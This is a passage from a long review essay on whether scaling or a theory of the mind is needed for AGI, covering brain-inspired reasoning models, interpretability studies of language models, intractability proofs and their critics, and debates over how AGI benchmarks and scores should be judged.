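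Sometimes a fairly small idea is enough to correct what a model learns. Networks trained to turn statements into questions used to learn the wrong rule, moving the first "is" to the front. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues that used the same data but a more realistic training objective. The model learned the right kind of rule, though nobody had written it in.

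Sutton doesn't think his lesson guarantees that language models will succeed. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models will be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, because language models depend on what people have written. Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, is more pessimistic about scaling. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, he lists 23 requirements, from connecting words to the world to coping with other people's incentives, and argues that scaling alone cannot meet them all. But he acknowledges that human beings are his only example, which makes it hard to separate what any general intelligence needs from what people happen to have. One way to test whether general intelligence needs a particular feature of the brain is to build that feature into a machine and then remove it.

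### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., June 2025) presented a network that seemed to show the value of imitating the brain. Because parts of the brain work at different speeds, the network had a slow module for overall planning and a fast one for details. It reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the early set of hidden-rule puzzles, with only 27 million parameters.

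*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize, which runs those puzzles, tested the model and then changed its parts one at a time. The model scored 32% on ARC Prize's secret puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a reader's summary. The brain-inspired part made little difference. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score fell by only about 5 points, as *ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports. An outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for improvement mattered much more. ARC Prize also found that most of the performance came from training on the puzzles used in the evaluation, and that training on other puzzles helped little.

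In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters and a single network, f, which does two jobs:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times

y ← f(y, z)

Here x is the puzzle, y is the current answer, and z is a set of working notes. The network revises its notes, then its answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The 45% is comparable to the roughly 40% that Wang and colleagues had reported, not to the 32% on secret puzzles.

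Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained versions of her model on very hard Sudoku puzzles, each with one feature changed.

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| with four layers, not two | 79.5% |
| without averaging the parameters over time | 79.9% |
| with more sets of working notes | 77.6% |
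| trained only through the last step | 56.5% |

Restoring the two separate networks, which were meant to resemble the brain, lowered the score by 5 points. Restoring the earlier model's training shortcut, which calculated corrections from the last step alone, lowered it by 31. The biggest improvement therefore came from better training mathematics, which had nothing to do with how brains are organised.

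The tiny model is also much less general than its scores suggest. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that each puzzle comes with an identification number the model has seen in training, and that replacing this number with a blank or random one reduces accuracy to zero. Nearly 11 points of the model's score come from a vote over 1,000 attempts at altered versions of each puzzle. The model also reaches most of its accuracy in the first round of revision, so the loop may matter more during training than afterwards. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a network with few parameters can still require a lot of computing, because it uses the same parameters repeatedly.

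This tested only one loose analogy with the brain, and a design based on a detailed theory of how people solve such puzzles might have done better. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about crediting a system's success to its resemblance to the brain, since the model's creators did this and were apparently wrong. The result isn't evidence for pure scaling either, since the smaller model's advantage came from better ideas.

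### A workspace in a language model

Developers have built large language models that hold long conversations, but they did not design the procedures inside the models and understand only part of how they work. Futrell and Mahowald quote Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who suspect that a terabyte-sized model may be impossible to explain briefly enough for people to grasp. Futrell and Mahowald are more hopeful, and point out that linguists' concepts have helped researchers find grammatical structure inside the models. In recent studies, researchers have looked inside these systems for parts that resemble the human mind.

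In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that they had found something like the global workspace, which proponents of that theory think makes information available throughout the brain. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. At each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers, h, for each token. The researchers calculated how a small change to that list would affect the final layer, both at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

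J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular prompt. The researchers combined J with the model's last step, which turns numbers into words, to get a ranked list of words the model was disposed to say. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared on the list, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

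Only a few of these concepts are strongly active at once, as the theory suggests. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and understood what it read, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another test, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new concepts. This is good evidence that the model uses these concepts rather than merely containing them.

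The resemblance to the brain is incomplete. In workspace theory, separate processors compete to send information to the workspace, which broadcasts it back to them in a loop. A language model has no clearly separate processors, and the broadcast that Gurnee and colleagues found goes only from earlier layers to later ones. They couldn't tell whether anything like the brain's sudden ignition happens in the model. Their method mainly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

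Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory and responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic's researchers changed their report partly in response to the pair's questions. This was a useful check, but the theory is still disputed, and the large test of it in human brains found no sign of the second burst of activity it predicts. Finding a similar structure in Claude can't settle whether the theory is right about people.

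### Separate parts for separate tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, a study from August 2026, looked for a different kind of resemblance. The human brain uses largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about physical objects. The team chose 46 tasks from these four areas and tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. For each task, they wrote pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each artificial neuron contributed to the answer:

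contribution ≈ (difference in the neuron's activity) × (effect of its activity on the answer)

If a neuron's activity differs by 0.6 between the two questions, and each unit of activity shifts the model's preference between the answers by 0.5, the neuron's estimated contribution is 0.3. The team kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compared the tasks.

Tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different areas shared 3.0%. To check that the neurons mattered, the team replaced their activity with activity from the other question in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks from the same area and by 2.5 points on tasks from different areas.

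| Neurons disrupted | Fall on other tasks in the same area | Fall in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Shared vocabulary can't easily explain the whole pattern. GPT-2, an older model that can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues used 46 tasks, which let them check whether damage affected a whole area or just one task. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment used only three games, too few to show what a transistor was for.

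Even so, most of the important neurons differed between tasks in the same area. The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker than for language. Researchers haven't tested many of the 46 tasks on people in a brain scanner, so the team assigned those tasks to brain networks partly by informed guess.

Han and colleagues compare their result to the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately because wings are a good way to fly. They suggest that separating the areas is likewise a good solution for any intelligent system, since it stops different computations from interfering with one another. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up some of the human divisions from it rather than developing them independently. A network that developed the same four areas without any human data would be much stronger evidence of a general principle.

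The two studies show some convergence, mainly in how a system divides up its work and makes information available. They don't show that a model's procedures match a person's, which would be a claim about Marr's algorithmic level. They matter more for the argument that a mind can be built without being understood, because training produced something like a workspace and separate areas without anyone specifying either. This weakens the worry that engineers will leave out a mechanism because nobody knows it is needed, although mechanisms for continual learning, for example, have not appeared in the same way.

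### Looking for a missing idea

Some prominent researchers think that scaling language models won't be enough, although they are not waiting for a theory of the mind. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, wants machines to learn models of the world from video and action. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture or JEPA, first compresses what it sees into a short description, s, and then predicts the next description. When it also takes account of an action, a, training reduces

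‖P(s_now, a) − s_next‖²

where P is the prediction. The system could cheat by giving everything the same description, which would make the error zero, so its designers have to prevent that. In a conversation about AI in science, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a similar idea in fluid dynamics. Engineers sometimes need only the lift and drag, and a network can predict these without simulating every detail of the flow.

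Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. In Meta's tests, a robot using it could pick up and place specific objects on request, succeeding 65–80% of the time with objects it had not seen before. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the approach to abstract plans such as entering a new market, but according to Transformer, planning with world models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

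Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to show the power of scaling in 2012. He now calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and says the field has returned to an "age of research", with much bigger computers. He thinks models generalise much worse than people do and need a new way of learning. Yet he expects systems that learn as people do within five to twenty years. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q how will AGI be built*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he gives a date while admitting that nobody knows the method. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has disclosed little about its method, so outsiders can't yet judge whether he has found the new way of learning.

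## Has learning human-level cognition from data been proved impossible?

Nobody has proved that a machine can't learn human-level cognition from data, although some researchers say they have. One group claims that the learning would take impossibly long, and another claims that minds are too complex for mathematics to model. If either is right, both scaling and Sutskever's search for a better way of learning are hopeless.

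### Intractable problems

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer can solve large cases. Suppose one method takes n² steps for a problem of size n, and another takes 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, the first method solves a problem of size 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while the second needs about 40 trillion years. A computer twice as fast would only let the second method handle size 101 in the same time.

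Many practical problems, such as fitting exams into a timetable without clashes, are "NP-hard". Nobody has found a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. A proof that a problem is NP-hard therefore shows that it is intractable only if they are right.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They assume for the sake of argument that cognition is a form of computation. They also give her perfect data and any learning method, present or future, and guarantee that a suitable program exists. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, uses these symbols:

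- s is a situation, written as a string of up to n binary digits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
- D is the distribution that her examples come from. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour.
- A is the program she is looking for, which takes in a situation and produces a behaviour. Its description can be at most K digits long.
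- ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat guessing.
- δ(n) is the lowest acceptable probability that her method finds such a program.

With probability of at least δ(n), she has to find a program for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do, and |B_s| / |B| is the probability of doing so by guessing. If there are four possible behaviours and a person would show only one of them, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. In this example, with n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², A would need to be right only 25.01% of the time.

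To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that pair a string x of n binary digits with a single digit y. She is promised that either some fast program of at most k digits always gets y right from x, or no program of that length beats guessing by more than a margin that becomes negligible as n grows. She has to find out which is true. The problem is hard even though the two cases are so different. Its difficulty follows from Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which settled a long-standing question by proving that learning efficient programs is NP-hard.

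The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method, M, that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K equal to k, and give M the examples.
3. M produces a program. Test it on fresh examples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. Even if M succeeds in only 1% of runs, the chance that 500 runs all fail is about 0.7%.
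5. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This procedure would almost always give the right answer. If a perfect program exists, M will eventually find one that beats guessing, and if no short program beats guessing, M can't find one. Every step is fast in the technical sense, so M would give a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Therefore, if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, M can't exist.

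Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that deviates from human behaviour in an enormous number of situations. They draw the same conclusion about separate abilities such as language and perception. They think building a mind piece by piece would not help, because combining the pieces would be intractable. In a 2026 restatement, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

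### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof goes wrong where M receives the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples can come from any distribution that fits the promise, including ones that look like the output of a secret code. But Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is one highly structured distribution. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they react to contain edges, surfaces and objects. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail completely on the secret code, so it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

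According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix does require M to work for any distribution. With that requirement, the proof holds, but it concerns the much harder task of learning any function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions can't be learned efficiently, but a particular function, such as the one that describes human cognition, may still be learnable.

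Guerzhoy also points out that nothing in the mathematics is specific to human behaviour. Anyone could replace "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that learning to classify them is intractable. Yet Sutskever and two colleagues trained a network to do it in 2012. The example is useful, though it seems only to restate the objection, because it applies the proof to a case where the conclusion is known to be false.

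Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be rescued by arguing that human behaviour includes nearly everything because people can follow any set of instructions. The reason is that people can't hold much in mind at once. They usually carry out long procedures with pen and paper, and if the data include their written steps, learning the procedure may be easy. Other behaviour is unpredictable. For example, if a spy encrypts messages with a secret list of random digits, no learner can predict the result without the list. Another person couldn't either, so a machine's failure would not show that it lacked human intelligence.

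The theorem also fits poorly with what existing systems do. Writing is human behaviour, and language models choose a next word that a person might have written far more often than a random choice from the dictionary would. Yet van Rooij and colleagues say that today's AI fails even their very low standard of slightly beating chance. They can reply that writing is only part of what people do and that careful tests keep revealing mistakes a person wouldn't make. Those mistakes are real, but a system can make them and still perform well above chance.

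The main text of the 2026 restatement does not address Guerzhoy's objection. But Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown the opposite. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and accepts that people may never find a learning method suited to producing it.

### Why inductive bias matters

A method's suitability would depend on its inductive bias, its preference for some generalisations over others. Suppose a bank's application form has ten boxes, each ticked or blank, and a trainee has to learn from past forms which applications the bank approves. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to fill in the form. A rule assigns yes or no to each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

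Suppose the trainee has seen the bank's decision on 1,000 of the 1,024 possible forms. Each of the remaining 24 could be a yes or a no, so 2²⁴ rules, about 16.8 million, still fit everything she has seen. For any one of those 24 forms, exactly half of these rules give a yes. If she considers all of them equally likely, she can only guess, even though she has seen nearly 98% of the forms.

Now suppose she assumes that the bank approves a form exactly when two particular boxes are both ticked. There are only 45 possible pairs. If she sees forms filled in at random, a wrong pair that shares one box with the right pair will give the wrong answer on a quarter of them. Its chance of fitting 36 forms is about 0.003% (0.75³⁶ ≈ 0.00003), and a pair that shares no box is even less likely to fit. The chance that any of the 44 wrong pairs still fits is about 1 in 2,000. With this assumption, she learns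 more from a few dozen forms than she did from 1,000 without it.

Her assumption works only because it is true of this bank. At a bank that approved forms with an odd number of ticks, it would be useless. The No Free Lunch theorems generalize this point by showing that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. People can still find a better method for a particular problem, though Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns that the theorems are often misread as ruling this out. For photographs, engineers found convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture.

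The Ingenia theorem also involves the time needed to find a program. Dr. Ingenia knows that a short program fits her data, so she may have enough examples to identify it but too little time to find it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 binary digits, far too many to try. A good bias also helps here by narrowing the search. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported on an early presentation of the theorem and described the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The trainee's belief about pairs of boxes is one such assumption.

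A theory of the mind could supply such assumptions, since it would rule out most of the distributions that human behaviour might have followed. Trial and error can also produce a bias that works, as it did in evolution. A theorem about all distributions can't establish how likely engineers are to find one, because that depends on people and learning methods.

### Minds as complex systems

In their October 2026 essay *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith defend the thesis of their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. Smith is a philosopher, and Landgrebe founded the company Cognotekt. They argue that computers can only run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can make an adequate model of a human mind, even with faster computers.

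They think modelling fails because people are complex systems. Such a system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They say this also makes it non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages over many cases don't show what happens in one case over time. They illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the players' average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her money. If she starts with £100 and wins half of 100 rounds, she ends up with about 52p. The average over all possible players is more than £13,000, because a very few become extremely rich.

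This matters for machine learning because a developer judges a model by its average error on past examples,

(1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where m is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference. This average is a reliable guide to future errors only if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that for human intelligence they never do. The danger is real. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes models that did perfectly on new examples from their training distribution and no better than chance on examples from another.

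But a method without a guarantee may still work. Waymo's cars drive themselves in areas the company chooses, where the people, weather and roadworks are never quite the same as in training. A non-ergodic process can also be described mathematically, as the gamble is, completely, in a few lines of arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the gamble has a regularity that real complex systems lack. Their conclusion therefore depends on human behaviour having too few recurring patterns to learn from. Yet they accept that language models capture mostly correct syntax, which is one such pattern, so they have to show that learning stops short of general intelligence.

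One of their reasons is that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to work, which they infer from the effects of drugs and brain disease. Some brain damage does impair thinking generally. But Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories after brain surgery, still scored above average on an intelligence test, so at least some abilities don't depend on every part of the system.

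### Modelling a brain and matching its abilities

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger when it concerns modelling a particular brain. Nobody can write down equations that predict what Magnus Carlsen will think next. But chess programs beat him without anyone having to model his brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules, so it is what they call a logic system, which explicit equations can describe. Conversation is a better test. In an earlier paper, they argued that AI can't emulate dialogue because the speakers' intentions and the context keep changing. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and they learned to do it without anyone modelling a speaker's brain.

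They also discuss Deutsch's argument that AGI is possible because a computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Physicists call its premise the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Landgrebe and Smith have three answers:

- The principle is a conjecture that nobody has proved.
- A simulation needs the right equations and the starting state, and nobody could measure these for a brain of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and its surroundings.
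- Even an exact simulation of one brain would only follow one possible course of events, and would not predict an open environment.

The point about measurement is a good answer to anyone who thinks physics makes AGI achievable in practice. The point about prediction sets too high a standard for AGI. No human brain can predict an open environment either, yet an exact simulation of a brain could presumably do whatever its owner could, which would make it an AGI by the usual definitions.

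They treat a mathematical result about neural networks similarly. A network with enough artificial neurons can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. They correctly object that this doesn't show that training will find the right parameters, and that it assumes a fixed function. The result removes one possible obstacle to AGI without showing that engineers can overcome the others.

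The central disagreement is about what a machine would need. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond suitably to situations they have not been prepared for, and they call this intelligence. As materialists, they think brains do this by physical means. A brain evidently manages it without containing an adequate mathematical model of itself or the world, and Landgrebe and Smith have not shown why a trained network would need one.

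### Their answer on benchmarks

Supporters of AGI also point to rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of the scores are unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, after an audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model often failed. Some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the published solutions, so they had probably seen them in training, which would raise scores. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses software that was not public, leading models scored about 23% when it came out, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are also harder.

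A bad test doesn't show that an ability is missing, and they say it would be a mistake to treat the failures of benchmarks as support for their claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They also accept that models make measurable progress on tests designed to prevent leaks.

However, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on token sequences absent from their training material. Their earlier essay, *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, similarly described language models as capturing the most frequent, regular patterns in text. GPT-6 Astra's answer to Erdős's 1931 question is hard to reconcile with this, since the proof can't have been a frequent pattern in its training data. Landgrebe and Smith can again reply that mathematics has fixed rules. Open-ended work, where the tasks are new each time and developers can't train for them, would test their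 prediction more fairly, and they expect machines to fail there too.

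## Without a theory, how can anyone tell how close a system is?

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail at open-ended work. Even if one succeeded, the argument would continue, because people already disagree about what machines' successes show. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four researchers who think general intelligence has arrived. The replies are a good test of the recognition argument, the claim that without a theory of the mind, nobody can tell whether a machine has general intelligence.

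### Judging by behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But people don't need one for clear cases, and can tell that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. People also recognise it in each other from conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

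Chen and colleagues sort the evidence of general intelligence into three tiers, according to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California San Diego, where all four work. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. They say that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

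Johnson also mentions a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. This is odd evidence that a machine matches people, because judges who pick the machine over a person must be relying on signs of humanity that people often fail to show.

Some objections concern the definition. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Their treatment of learning has a similar problem. They say that slow learning does not mean less intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but people also use their minds to learn unfamiliar games and new jobs,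 so a definition that covers almost all human tasks should count that learning.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a system could be general, as Agüera y Arcas says the first large language models were, and still fall well short of people in some abilities that AGI is supposed to include.

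### What the mechanism explains

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. Nobody fully understands the mechanism of the human mind, so there is no rival explanation when a person behaves intelligently. But engineers designed the language model and know that it works by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain the model's output without assuming understanding or intelligence. He accepts that AGI may be possible, but says that establishing that a system has it would require behaviour that the system's known mechanism could not fully explain.

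His argument depends on how much engineers know. They know the training objective and can follow every multiplication in the network. Suppose two small networks train on sums of two-digit numbers. One stores all 10,000 answers, and the other develops a procedure that carries digits. Both make no mistakes on these sums, but the first will fail on three-digit numbers, while the second may succeed. The objective can't explain this difference because it was the same for both. Someone who wants to explain their answers has to find out what each network learned. In Marr's terms, the objective specifies the task but not the algorithm.

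Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says in Johnson's article that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Researchers had to search Claude to find something like a workspace, because they could not deduce it from the fact that Claude predicts tokens. Current methods also include reinforcement learning, so token prediction does not fully describe them.

Vannacci's standard would also be impossible for any machine to meet, however intelligent it was. A machine's mechanism produces everything it does, so a complete account of the mechanism will always explain the behaviour. The same is presumably true of brains, but if neuroscientists one day explained every step from a question to a person's answer, nobody would conclude that the person had not been thinking. Vannacci can reply that people are exempt because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but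 machines would still have no way to pass the test.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a better version of the objection in the discussion on Daily Nous. He imagines an enormous look-up table that contains a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would behave perfectly but have no intelligence. So behaviour is only evidence, and people should weigh it with everything else they know, including what produced it. A glance is normally enough to identify fruit in a grocer's shop, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making things that look like fruit.

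No language model is a table of this kind, because the table would be too large to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant, since his example only has to show that good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, and it does. But the size matters to someone weighing evidence, because it rules out one way of producing good conversation without intelligence, though others remain.

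Maudlin's point supports a modest form of the recognition argument. When one person judges another, she can assume they have the same kind of brain, so an answer that would have required thought from her probably required it from him. She can't assume this about a machine. Chen and colleagues therefore need a different assumption. They use functionalism, and Salvaggio is right that it is itself a theory of mind.

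Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects to the evidence instead of the inference. He, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro also replied in *Nature*. They think claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Their longer paper, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, extends the complaint to correct solutions of open problems in mathematics. The complaint applies poorly there, because nobody can game a problem that has no known answer, but mathematics is only one part of human ability. Better and broader tests could meet this objection, and researchers have drawn on psychology to try to design them.

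### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty others, takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which groups human abilities by how test scores correlate. Psychologists give many tests to many people and look for scores that rise and fall together. In the simplest version of the mathematics, each person's score on test j is

scoreⱼ = λⱼ × ability + everything else

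where λⱼ measures how strongly the test depends on an ability that several tests share. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between two tests is λ₁ × λ₂. Two tests with values of 0.8 and 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.56. Psychologists work backwards from the correlations to the abilities. Over a century of such data produced a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

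Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted tasks from tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% is supposed to mean AGI.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning, including mindreading | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
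| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In the storage tasks, a tester might ask the system to name somebody it met yesterday or summarize a novel draft it read then. Neither model got any credit on these tasks. For retrieval, each model got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

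No model from 2026 has an official score. In August, the web page of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. People have to assess many of the tasks by hand, so nobody can simply rerun the test on each new release, as they can with most benchmarks.

GPT-5's score of 57% depends on how the ten components are weighted, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is a little over halfway to AGI. If storage counted for 30% and the other nine components shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, which is reasonable. But the correlations between people's scores can't show how much a mind's usefulness depends on its ability to store new memories.

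### The averaging rule

The method of combining the scores matters even more than the weights. Suppose a system scores 64% on nine components and 0% on the tenth. The ordinary mean, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses, is 57.6%, close to GPT-5's total. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 0, because one zero makes the product zero however high the other scores are.

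Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence needs adequate ability in every area, because the areas depend on each other. Reasoning uses working memory, for example, and learning is of little use if nothing lasts. He uses a family of averages that includes both rules,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where the s's are the ten scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses more heavily still. Fourati's measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

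| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues give, which makes little difference. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, which would make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces that score with one millionth and gets 16%. The result is sensitive to the replacement value, although Fourati describes it as small enough not to affect the scores. With the scores Hendrycks and colleagues published, a value of 1% would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to 39% and its coherence score to about 36%. Nobody measured either replacement value, and hardly any memory test could tell them apart.

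The geometric mean also makes some progress look much larger than the ordinary mean does. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to 30% of the maximum and nothing else changed, its ordinary mean would rise by 3 points, while its geometric mean, as Fourati calculates it, would rise from about 15% to 54%.

Fourati finds some support in ARC-AGI-2, the hard set of hidden-rule puzzles, where versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, closer to 24% than to 58%. The support is weak because percentages on different tests have no common unit, just as scores of 60% in French and 60% in physics don't show that a student has learned equal amounts of each.

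The case of Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories after his operation, shows what is wrong with both rules. If he had scored full marks on the other nine components and zero on storage, his ordinary mean would be 90% and his geometric mean would be 0%. Zero is too low for a man who could hold a conversation and did well on an intelligence test, but 90% does not reflect that he could not live on his own. A woman blind from birth would score zero on most of the visual tasks, yet she might be a judge or a professor. So some zeros matter far more than others. To know which, a researcher needs to know what the rest of the mind uses each ability for, which is the kind of thing a theory of the mind would explain.

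### Google DeepMind's profiles

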